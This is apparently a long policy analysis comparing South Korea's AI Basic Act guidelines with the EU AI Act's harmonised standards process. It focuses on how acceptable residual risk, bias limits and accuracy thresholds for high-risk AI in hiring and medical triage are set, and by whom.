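The ministry relied on three main models and printed matching passages from them beside each duty. It took practical checks from a guide to developing trustworthy AI that it published with the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), Korea's standards body for information technology. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplied a flexible, voluntary process. The EU AI Act supplied the idea of acting before harm occurs, along with passages on risk management, human oversight and technical documents.

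The Korean guideline draws on both the NIST framework and the EU Act for residual risk, but the two fit together badly. It cites the part of the NIST framework in which an organisation matches its risk management to its own tolerance for risk, and Article 9(5) of the EU Act, which covers the risk that remains after treatment. The EU provision belongs to a binding law, with a formal assessment before a system goes on the market. The guideline adopts the language of residual risk without the legal force, so in practice it follows the NIST approach. It also weakens its own requirement for independent checks. It says early on that operators above "a certain size" must have an independent internal or external check, without giving the size, but the chapter on testing only suggests that operators consider one.

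The ministry's use of the TTA guide is easier to measure because an appendix marks 35 of the guide's 69 checks as related to the legal duties. The other 34 include all 13 checks on removing bias from data, from models, and from source code and interfaces. One of these checks is whether the developer has chosen a quantitative measure of bias and tracks it. The ministry says the excluded checks still matter but are too specific to be legal duties. It did keep a related check on having a procedure for reporting ethical problems such as discrimination.

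That reasoning is hard to accept for hiring and lending, where discrimination is among the most obvious dangers. The guideline is also not binding, and its stated purpose is to make conceptual duties specific, so it is odd to leave out checks because they are too specific.

### The hiring example

The operator guideline ends with a completed file for an invented company, Career00. Its product, AI-Career, reads CVs and cover letters, conducts video interviews and makes the final hiring decision. The main hazard the file lists is that these decisions will disadvantage particular groups.

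The company identifies the risk by comparing how well its models work for people of different race, sex and age. It analyses the risk by applying several performance measures and checking whether its training data is skewed. According to the file, the data includes 20,000 interview videos, and 65 per cent of the data comes from men and 35 per cent from women. The file contains no assessment of whether that split is a problem.

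The company then defines its severity and likelihood scales. Severity 5 means a loss of at least 100 million won, large-scale structural discrimination or a direct effect on a rejection. Severity 1 means a display error with almost no effect on results. Likelihood runs from 1, for something with no record of happening, to 5, for something that happens every week. The file doesn't specify whose loss counts, so a company could take it to mean its own.

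The summary also gives no score for its own hazard, but a reader can try to estimate one. AI-Career makes the hiring decision itself, so discrimination would directly affect rejections and rate a 5 for severity. A product that has not launched has no record of incidents, so its likelihood is 1 unless similar products have caused known cases. With a likelihood of 1, the total is 6, a low risk and the same score as a harmless display error that occurs every week. If discrimination came to light every quarter, the total would rise to 8, but by then the system would have rejected people unfairly for months.

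To treat the risk, the company develops fairness measures and evaluates its models regularly. Staff compare results between groups every month and record them in a register. If the shares of each group recommended for hiring differ by more than "the standard", they review all of the affected group's results again and adjust the model. The file doesn't give the standard. Suppose AI-Career recommends 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women with similar qualifications. A standard of 5 percentage points would trigger a review and a standard of 10 would not, and the guideline gives no basis for choosing between them.

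The only firm threshold triggers a warning to the client when the system's confidence in a result falls below 0.80. This is sensible, but confidence does not measure bias, because a model trained on biased decisions can repeat them with high confidence.

The file is also inconsistent about human oversight. It describes a product that makes the final decision automatically, but later says the instructions forbid clients to reject an applicant based only on its output. Both can't be true of the same hiring process, and which one is true determines whether a person ever looks at a rejected applicant.

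The file ends with the self-check list, where "yes" is ticked for every question, including the one about residual risk. An inspector could learn from the file who signed it, which checks the company planned and where it keeps the results, but not how large a gap between men and women the company considers acceptable. A real company could put that figure in its risk register, but the template has no line for it.

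### Impact assessments and other laws

Under Article 35, operators should also assess how a high-impact system affects basic rights before offering it. *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls this an obligation, but the Korean text only requires operators to "make efforts" to do it. The main incentive is commercial, because public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed. A company that sells to schools or ministries therefore has much more reason to do an assessment than one that sells only to private employers.

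The impact assessment guideline's method is stronger on rights than the risk chapter. The operator first describes how the system works, without making value judgements. It then imagines how the system could go wrong, including in unlikely ways, and identifies the constitutional rights at stake in each scenario. In one example, a hospital system trained on biased records considers homelessness when judging how urgent a case is. It directs a homeless patient to an alcohol programme, which delays treatment and threatens the patient's right to life. The guideline also includes doctors whose judgement the system constrains and patients from other disadvantaged groups among those affected.

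The operator estimates how likely each scenario is and selects those that need action only at the end. It makes this selection itself or pays a third party to do the assessment. The method is therefore good for identifying which harms might count, but gives much less guidance on how much of each is tolerable. The ministry modelled it partly on UNESCO's ethical impact assessment and intends to update it to match the EU's assessment of fundamental rights, whose template was not yet available.

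Operators can also meet their Article 34 duties through other laws. The Act treats an operator as having complied if it has taken equivalent measures under a law listed in an annex to the decree, which saves it from documenting the same control twice. Whether people are equally well protected depends on how closely the other law matches the Act. The operator guideline compares several related laws with the Act, without stating that they all qualify, and the differences are large. For example, security duties under data protection law deal with leaks and misuse of personal data, and would do little about a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the other law is stronger. Under the Personal Information Protection Act, a person can refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights, while the AI Basic Act offers an explanation.

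### The argument over the light design

The government has said it will "prioritise promotion over regulation", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, 양 (2025), a labour researcher, also argues that the Act leans towards industry and that it mixes European rights protection with American industrial policy. He objects that it contains nothing on social security, and wants the decree and the rules below it to fill the gap.

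There are good reasons to start with light requirements. A water plant and a hiring tool can't be held to the same test threshold, which favours open wording. Not all small firms can afford a separate safety department, and the guideline lets them give the job to existing staff. Companies also had little time to prepare. According to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the ministry missed its own deadline of June 2025 and published the first draft decree on 8 September, four and a half months before the Act took effect. The operator guideline came out on the day the Act took effect.

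Critics think the Korean rules protect too few people, and too weakly. APC (2025), an international network of digital rights groups, objects to the narrow range of high-impact AI, the low penalties and the poor remedies for affected people. Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, points out that the EU bans some uses of AI, such as emotion recognition at work, while the Korean Act bans none. Fines are also delayed by at least a year, so an operator that sets a lax limit now faces little risk if its documents are in order.

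The case for flexibility is convincing for methods but much weaker for limits. Career00 probably does know best how to test AI-Career, but that doesn't mean it should decide how much discrimination job applicants must accept, since it earns money from the product and they bear the harm. The ministry could let operators choose their methods but ask each one to state its allowable level before testing, give reasons, and publish both with the summary the decree already requires. Companies would then have to defend their limits in public, and the ministry could compare those limits within each field before deciding whether to set its own.

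## How does a requirement of the EU AI Act become a harmonised standard?

Korea's ministry explains the safety duties in its AI law itself, while the EU leaves most of that work to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Their standards are voluntary, and following them gives providers the presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has cited the standards in the Official Journal. By October 2026, only one AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management, had been cited.

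### The requirements and the Commission's request

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I), or serves one of the listed uses, such as hiring, education or law enforcement (Annex III). Articles 9 to 15 set the essential requirements for these systems, from risk management and data quality to human oversight and accuracy. Article 17 also requires providers to run a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products.

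Most of these articles describe the required result only in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that sells software for marking exams can't tell from this whether software that marks 2 per cent of papers wrongly is accurate enough.

To get more detail, the Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which they may accept or refuse. It made the first request for AI in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced it with one that matches the final law. Eight of the new request's ten areas correspond to the essential requirements, and the other two are quality management and conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before it goes on the market.

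Under the request, the standards must address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and, where applicable, include testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". They must also reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice, not the latest research. Each standard needs an Annex Z, a table that matches its clauses to articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirements the standard leaves out.

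The request requires much less on limits. For accuracy, the standards must require providers to select their own metrics and levels, declare them and measure them reliably. The standards must themselves supply metrics and defined levels for particular kinds of system only "where justified". *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that it may not be possible to prescribe an accuracy threshold for every high-risk system. It recommends general requirements that make providers show that their chosen threshold is appropriate. Under such requirements, the exam-marking company would still choose its own error rate, but it would have to justify that choice using a method set out in the standard.

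### From a draft to the Official Journal

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, drafts the AI standards in working groups of experts. European Commission officials attend as "counsellors" to spot conflicts with the Act early, but the Commission stresses that they don't take part in the drafting.

Once a working group finishes a draft, the Commission examines it before the public enquiry. For harmonised standards in general, it uses outside specialists, known as HAS consultants, to compare the text with the request and the law. They only advise, and the Commission remains responsible for deciding whether to cite a standard.

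In the public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments in their own countries and vote on the draft. The draft passes if enough of these bodies support it and together they represent enough of the population. JTC 21 then works through the comments and revises the text. Normally the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final version, and if it succeeds, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

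A published standard gives providers the presumption of conformity under Article 40 of the AI Act only after the Commission has assessed the finished text and cited it in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. A provider that follows a cited standard on data quality, for example, gets no presumption that its human oversight complies.

The Commission writes the request for a standard and can refuse to cite the result, but it has much less control over the text drafted in between. If it finds a clause on testing too weak, it can't rewrite the clause itself, but it can refuse to cite the standard or cite it without that clause. Either choice leaves providers without a presumption of conformity on that point.

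### Why an existing international standard was not enough

CEN and CENELEC could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that explains how an organisation should manage its AI. This would have saved a good deal of time and let companies that sell worldwide use one system everywhere.

The EU bodies' main objection, as the JRC describes it, is that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. These aims can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 500 qualified applicants a year. Few of them ever find out why, so the employer expects to pay only €50,000 a year in claims, and a better tool would cost an extra €200,000. Keeping the old tool is a reasonable way to manage the small risk to the employer's objectives, even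 though 500 people a year lose a fair chance of a job.

ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to consider how their AI affects people, so the contrast is smaller in practice than in this example. But the JRC also objects that the international standards focus mainly on organisations, while the Act regulates products and each high-risk system must meet its requirements.

The request allows CEN and CENELEC to build on international standards that are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations. One draft, on the logs that AI systems keep of their own operation, comes from a joint project with ISO and IEC. JTC 21 expects the draft to support at least part of Article 12.

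CEN and CENELEC are also considering adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), they do not intend to harmonise it under the Act. Companies may therefore soon find two similarly titled European standards on managing AI. Some buyers will probably fail to notice that a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 would not bring a presumption of conformity.

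### EN 18286 as a worked case

JTC 21 sent its draft on quality management to public enquiry in late 2025. When the enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, the draft had fallen short of the required approval both by number of national members and by population, and had drawn 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed answers to the comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March for participants who wanted an answer reconsidered.

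The formal vote on the revised text closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month.

Digital Policy Alert records that EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement of the citation to 19 October. The two accounts are consistent, and neither mentions a restriction on the presumption of conformity. This is weak evidence that no restriction exists, because both accounts are short and the Commission can cite a standard with restrictions.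 A provider that wants to rely on EN 18286 needs to check the decision itself.

Which duties the presumption covers is also unclear. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 40 applies it to the requirements for high-risk systems, which end at Article 15, and the Commission's request describes it the same way. The quality management duty is in Article 17. A provider that follows EN 18286 has strong practical evidence that it meets that duty. But unless the 2026 amendments changed this, the formal presumption may extend only to the earlier requirements, such as technical documentation under Article 11, as far as the standard covers them.

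The October 2025 draft of the standard defines quality as compliance with everything the Act requires of providers. Its chapters cover a strategy for regulatory compliance, managers' responsibilities, testing, data management, suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale, and reports of serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights a system may affect, but it is "informative", so a provider can conform to the standard without following it.

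These are process and document requirements. An auditor could check whether the exam-marking company has a procedure for testing its software, has put somebody in charge of it and has kept the results, but could not use the quality management system to determine how many wrong marks are too many. For fundamental rights, the draft refers readers to an annex of prEN 18228, the risk management standard, which was still a working draft at the time.

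### Where the other standards stand

European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that all the other requested standards were still in development. The table adds more detailed stages from ETUC's February 2026 newsletter, so some drafts will have advanced since then. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act | Latest reported stage |
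|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Sent to the Commission before enquiry, with a revised scope awaiting approval (February 2026) |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Under revision, due at the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Under revision, due at the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
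| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12, 13 and 14 | Sent to the Commission before enquiry (February 2026) |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | About to go to the Commission (February 2026) |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | 12 | In enquiry until 10 February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity standard | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development (October 2026) |
| Conformity assessment standard | Checks before a system goes on the market | 43 | In development (October 2026) |

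The standards are arriving in an unfortunate order. Providers can now get a presumption of conformity for how they organise their work, but not yet for how they assess risk, choose data or measure accuracy, which matter more to the people a system affects.

The request covers only high-risk systems. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models, and it refers providers of these models to a code of practice.

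### Missed deadlines and a faster procedure

CEN and CENELEC told the Commission in September 2024 about significant delays, and they missed the first request's deadline of April 2025. The Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025 and set a new deadline of 31 August, 69 days later. The new request also gave them two months to submit an updated work plan and required progress reports every three months, so the plan was due about a week before the finished standards, and the first regular progress report about three weeks after them. CEN and CENELEC missed the new deadline too, and it is hard to believe that anyone expected them to meet it.

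According to the JRC, the early delays arose because the experts often found it hard to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. They had few examples of product standards that also protect fundamental rights, and by 2024 JTC 21 had listed 37 activities in support of the Act. The Act's open wording probably contributed to the delay, because JTC 21 works by consensus and includes many of the same conflicting interests as the legislature.

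*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025 to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. If a draft passed the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish it. They would leave any comments from the enquiry to the next version, which JTC 21 would start immediately after publication.

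CEN and CENELEC defend this as a temporary response to urgent demand, and point out that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders. But an open enquiry is less useful if comments can't change the text. Suppose a patients' group shows that a clause on testing lets providers leave out elderly patients. If the draft passes anyway, the standard will be published with the flawed clause, and providers may rely on it for years unless the Commission notices the flaw and refuses to cite the clause.

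The measure also gives national standards bodies more reason to vote against drafts they broadly support. A body that wants one serious correction to such a draft would normally vote yes and expect the committee to deal with its comment. Under the faster procedure, a yes vote helps to postpone the correction.

The draft of EN 18286 failed its enquiry, so the committee had to work through the comments and hold a formal vote. If the draft had narrowly passed, CEN and CENELEC could have published it under the faster procedure and left all 1,288 comments for later. The failed enquiry did not cause a very long delay, since the Official Journal cited the standard less than nine months after the enquiry closed.

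In November 2026 the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to be more open about the work on these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The EU changed the law after the standards were delayed, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026. Its recitals give the delayed standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, along with the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the law, it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems would have started to apply.

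The duties for the uses listed in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in the regulated products of Annex I begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. The adopted law sets fixed dates instead. This gives companies and the public more certainty, and it prevents companies that help draft the standards from postponing their own duties by working slowly. But the duties will now start whether or not the standards exist.

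The argument for the delay is strongest for small providers. Without standards, each would have had to work out what Articles 9 to 15 require, with no presumption of conformity to rely on if an authority disagreed. The argument against the delay is that harmonised standards are voluntary, so the duties could have applied without them. If a biased tool rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant will not have the Act's protection because experts could not agree on the text of the standards in time.

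Even the new dates leave little time. EN 18286 took about a year to go from the draft for enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft that enters its enquiry in December 2026 will be cited around the time the Annex III duties begin. Skipping the formal vote might save several months, but providers also need time to apply the standard. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may also have to extend it for the remaining standards.

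### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write the missing technical requirements itself, as "common specifications" in a binding implementing act. It may do so if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss its deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or do too little for fundamental rights. It cannot do so if the Official Journal already cites a suitable standard or is expected to cite one within a reasonable period.

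Providers that follow common specifications get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow a harmonised standard. Providers that choose another method must show that it is at least as good, so they are under more pressure to follow common specifications than standards. Once a harmonised standard covering the same requirements is cited in the Official Journal, the Commission must repeal the corresponding specifications.

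CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines, so the Commission could argue that it has had grounds to adopt common specifications since 2025. But as long as drafts are moving forward, CEN and CENELEC can argue that a citation is likely within a reasonable period. Under a recital of the Act (Springlex, 2024), the Commission should also take account of technical complexity before it responds to a delay with common specifications, and it described the subject as complex and novel in its own standardisation request. So far it has chosen to extend the deadline and propose later dates for the duties.

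Common specifications would make it clearer who is responsible for the content. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, and representatives of the member states vote on its implementing acts, whereas nobody elects the members of JTC 21. But the Commission would need the same experts, many of whom already sit on JTC 21, and would face the same disagreements about what to require. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the Commission will have to write specifications in a hurry, ask the legislature for another postponement, or leave each provider to persuade the authorities that its own method is good enough.

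## Who decides how much risk from high-risk AI is acceptable in the EU?

Article 9(5) of the AI Act contains the EU's main rule on acceptable risk for high-risk AI. After a provider has taken safety measures, the residual risk from each hazard and from the system overall must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't specify who makes this judgement or by what measure. In practice the provider makes it first, because the Act holds providers responsible for meeting Article 9 and lets most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. prEN 18228, the draft European standard on risk management, would also let providers set the limit on acceptable risk.

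### Effort and result

Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must also be acceptable. A provider can take all these steps and still not comply, because even the best feasible design may be too dangerous.

Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes Article 9 as a backup to the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and human oversight. Those requirements will not remove every risk, so Article 9 requires providers to identify the remaining risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. Schuett was analysing the 2021 proposal, but the adopted Act has the same structure. On this reading, a provider can't defend an unacceptable risk by showing that it met all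 the other requirements.

Article 9(3) of the AI Act limits the whole of Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it excludes grave risks that no provider could reasonably reduce, even though a test of acceptability matters most for such risks. A court would probably try to avoid that result.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act into a questionnaire for providers of hiring software. Some of its questions on Article 9(5) ask for the residual risk of each hazard and of the whole system. Another asks, "How do you define 'acceptable residual risk'?" That is a fair translation of the article, since the provider has to define the term.

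The 2021 proposal also required providers to tell users about the residual risks that the providers had accepted, but the adopted paragraph omits this requirement. Providers must still state their system's accuracy in its instructions, so a hospital can learn how often a product fails but may not learn what failure rate the provider would have tolerated.

### What the draft standard asks of providers

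CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the version of prEN 18228 that went to public enquiry in May 2026. Under its scope, each provider must set its own objective criteria for accepting a risk, but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels". According to the introduction, the provider also applies these criteria to decide whether the residual risks are acceptable, taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art.

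An earlier scope, which ETUC described in February 2026, was broader. It included methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk, and it considered effects on markets and society at large. The May scope mentions neither. Outsiders can't trace the reasons because JTC 21 shares its minutes only with its members. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission justified this by citing data protection and copyright.

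CEN and CENELEC's national members sell the full draft. The free sample ends partway through the definitions, so the public can see only the headings of the main clauses, which show the order of work. Under clause 4.2.2, management adopts a policy for establishing the criteria for acceptable risk. The provider then sets and updates criteria for individual residual risks under clause 4.4.2, and sets criteria for the overall residual risk under clause 4.4.3. Next, it analyses and evaluates its risks, tests the system and controls the risks. Clause 9.3 covers the evaluation of each residual risk, clause 10 covers the overall residual risk, and clause 12 covers the information the provider collects before and after sale.

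Setting the criteria before seeing the results is sensible. If the clauses require this order, a provider can't run its tests first and then declare the results acceptable. But clause 4.4.2 also covers updates, and its heading alone isn't enough to tell whether a provider may loosen a limit after a bad test.

The separate criteria for overall risk matter because small risks add up. Suppose triage software, which sorts emergency patients by urgency, can miss an urgent patient for five reasons, such as unusual symptoms or a missing medical record. The provider accepts a 1 per cent chance of each. If the errors never overlap, the software misses 5 per cent of urgent patients, even though every hazard is within its own limit.

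Clause 9.1 sets a hierarchy of risk control, presumably in the order given in Article 9(5). The triage provider would first improve its model, then add a safeguard such as a nurse's review of uncertain cases, and only then rely on warnings in the instructions. Without this order, a provider would be tempted to start with the warnings, which cost almost nothing and shift the work to hospital staff.

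The draft defines objective evidence as data supporting the existence or truth of something. Such data can show that software misses 5 per cent of urgent patients, or that nurses miss 6 per cent, but it can't show that 5 per cent is acceptable. "Objective criteria" are therefore probably criteria that another person could check, which doesn't make them the right ones. Annex D, which is one page long, covers objective evidence for the criteria. Annex C, on fundamental rights, is five pages long and includes a section on acceptability criteria for interferences with rights. Both annexes are only "informative".

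iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a sales page with a longer sample of the draft, includes its definition of consultation. A note describes consultation, including with affected people, as "useful" for considering different views when a provider defines its criteria. A note of this kind doesn't oblige anyone to consult. Clause 4.4 may contain such a duty, but none of its headings mentions one.

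The link to the standard on bias also looks weaker than *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reported. According to that paper, published a month before the enquiry draft, prEN 18228 makes the bias standard part of its own requirements. The enquiry draft does this only for the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight.

### The 2026 enquiry

JTC 21's members sent many comments on the draft in an internal ballot in June 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The public enquiry began on 7 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gives its closing date as the end of July. National bodies set their own comment periods, which ended on 30 June in Greece, according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and on 9 July in Finland, according to SFS (2026).

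Unusually, Germany's standards body, DIN, first issued the draft in English only, then withdrew that edition and published one with a German translation. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a comment period for the new edition from 11 September to 11 November, well after the European enquiry was due to close. It is unclear whether these comments could still influence the German vote.

CEN and CENELEC do not seem to have published the result by early December 2026. If the draft passed, they can skip the formal vote under their faster procedure, and a comment asking for maximum levels of risk would have to wait for the next version. If it failed, as the quality management draft did, the committee must work through the comments first. iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. That is a month after the Commission's request expires and eight months before the Annex III duties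 begin. The Commission would still have to cite the standard during those eight months.

### Two triage systems

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, sell AI for triage in emergency departments. Each system handles 2,000 urgent cases a year. Alder accepts missing 1 per cent of them, or 20 people, while Birch accepts missing 5 per cent, or 100 people. Both companies test their systems and stay within the limits they set.

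Judging by the public parts of prEN 18228, Alder and Birch could both conform to it. Alder can base its criterion on the best software available, and Birch can cite a study in which experienced nurses missed 6 per cent of urgent cases. An auditor could check whether Birch's study is sound and whether its managers approved the policy, but the draft sets no risk limit that would rule out a 5 per cent miss rate.

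The Act's test of effort is a greater obstacle for Birch. If Alder's system really misses only 1 per cent, an authority could argue that a lower rate is technically feasible and that Birch has not done enough. But suppose each system also assesses 8,000 non-urgent patients a year, and Alder's wrongly marks 3,200 of them as urgent while Birch's marks 800. Over the year, staff would have 5,180 patients in the urgent queue with Alder's system and 2,700 with Birch's. Birch could then argue that copying Alder would delay treatment for the people who need it most, though whether it would depends on how many staff the hospital has.

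Other parts of the Act help less. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9(8) requires tests against thresholds set in advance, but the provider chooses the figures. The draft repeats the ISO/IEC guide's definition of acceptable risk, which depends on society's current values. If the public would be appalled by 100 missed patients, Birch's limit arguably fails this definition. But Birch itself has to determine what those values are, and it has a strong incentive to conclude that they allow 5 per cent.

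Someone outside the company may still intervene. Triage software usually also counts as a medical device, so an independent assessment body would normally review it before sale. A public hospital must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, and it can also buy Alder's instead. Under Article 82, a national authority can demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. None of this sets a risk limit for Birch in advance, and a hospital that sees only Birch's sales material may not know that a stricter competitor exists.

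If the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal, the resulting presumption of conformity would strengthen Birch's position, though by how much is debatable. The presumption extends only to what a standard covers, so an authority could argue that a standard without acceptable risk levels covers the process of setting a limit but not the limit itself. Birch would reply that the standard covers Article 9 as a whole and that Birch met all of its requirements. The draft's Annex ZA, which links its clauses to the Act, may settle this, so it deserves close attention before the Commission cites the standard.

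### How far must a provider go?

The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this requirement is unworkable if providers cannot take cost into account. A provider can always add one more safety measure, and the phrase doesn't define when it has done enough. They expected companies to weigh costs anyway and hide the calculation.

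They preferred a test of reasonableness, drawn from the law of negligence. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of a precaution and its effect on the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent most road deaths but remove most of the benefits of driving. They wanted safety to count for more than the burden of precautions. One option they favoured was the rule from British safety law that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, a company may refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and any uncertainty counts in favour of safety.

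Suppose Birch could license records from more hospitals for €300,000 a year, which would reduce its missed cases from 100 to 40. That is €5,000 for each missed case avoided, and any of these tests would require it. A further measure would reduce missed cases from 40 to 30 for €6 million a year, or €600,000 for each case avoided. A strict reading of "as far as possible" requires this as well. Under a test of reasonableness, the answer depends on what happens to the patients who are missed. If one in ten of them dies, the measure costs €6 million for each life saved, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate.

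The adopted Act matches neither position exactly. The European Parliament had proposed that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and reduced "as far as technically feasible", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. The final Article 9(5) includes "as far as technically feasible" but not "reasonably". Stakeholder involvement appears only in a recital, which isn't binding. "Technically feasible" alone seems to rule out considering cost. But Article 9 also covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" reduce, requires "appropriate and targeted" measures, and aims for an appropriate balance in carrying them out.

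In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) concludes that the final Act adopts the British approach, under which providers must keep reducing risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefits. Given the rest of Article 9, this is more convincing than a reading that ignores cost. However, Article 9 does not contain the words "grossly disproportionate", and a court could choose a stricter or looser ratio of cost to benefit.

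Even so, reasonableness mainly determines how much effort is enough. Birch might take every reasonable measure and still miss 40 patients, and someone would then have to decide whether 40 is acceptable. Teichmann and Fraser and Bello y Villarino agree that a system shouldn't go into use if its risk is still too high after those measures. Of the three readings, only the ISO/IEC definition based on the values of society directly addresses whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't explain how to discover those values. In 2000 the Commission called the judgement of acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility", but under the draft standard a company's managers would make that judgement first.

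Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels of risk over time. JTC 21 has now declined to set those levels in the standard where they would most naturally belong, which leaves the task to regulators.

### The precedent in medical devices

The draft's approach comes from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The sentence on acceptable risk levels in the draft's scope is almost identical to one in the 2019 edition of ISO 14971, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers". Medical device makers have long set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the method is at least workable, but it has also caused a dispute that AI providers may soon repeat.

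European medical device law required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, but ISO 14971 treated this as much the same as reducing them as far as reasonably practicable. Many manufacturers scored their risks and did nothing more about those with low scores. The Commission objected in 2010, and a European edition of the standard then made clear that manufacturers had to reduce every risk as far as possible, without considering cost.

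Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that, under the strict rule, the independent bodies that certify devices said they were unsure where a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. At least one piece of advice to manufacturers was to put any cost analysis in a separate document. In practice, assessors came to accept state-of-the-art measures as proof that a manufacturer had done enough. Since "state of the art" roughly means good practice in the industry, the industry's own practices ended up setting the limit. The prEN 18228 draft also relies on the state of the art, in much the same sense.

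The 2017 medical device regulation made the law clearer by defining "as far as possible" as reducing risk without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. For example, lowering the power of an electrosurgical tool, which cuts tissue with electric current, would make burns less likely. But below a certain level the tool would no longer cut, so the manufacturer doesn't have to lower the power that far. The AI Act has no equivalent definition, and Article 9 doesn't mention benefits.

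The comparison with medical devices supports prEN 18228 best for products like triage software, and less well for hiring software, which lacks several of the same safeguards. The patient who bears the risk of a medical device usually also gets the benefit, so a manufacturer weighing one against the other is at least considering the same person's interests. An independent body also reviews most devices that pose more than a low risk, and clinical studies provide evidence about injuries. In hiring, the employer gets most of the benefit of cheaper screening, while rejected applicants bear the risk of discrimination. The provider normally does its own assessment, and applicants who never get an interview rarely know why.

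### Measuring risks to fundamental rights

The draft keeps the usual product safety definition of risk but extends "harm" to any interference with a fundamental right, whether or not it causes damage. In the draft's example, someone who looks at another person's private information without consent interferes with that person's privacy, even if nothing else happens and the victim never notices.

This protects people whose injuries would never appear in hospital statistics, but it makes risk much harder to calculate. The draft does not require severity to be a number. A provider then has to compare harms without a common unit, for example a small chance of a broken leg and a large chance that strangers read someone's medical history.

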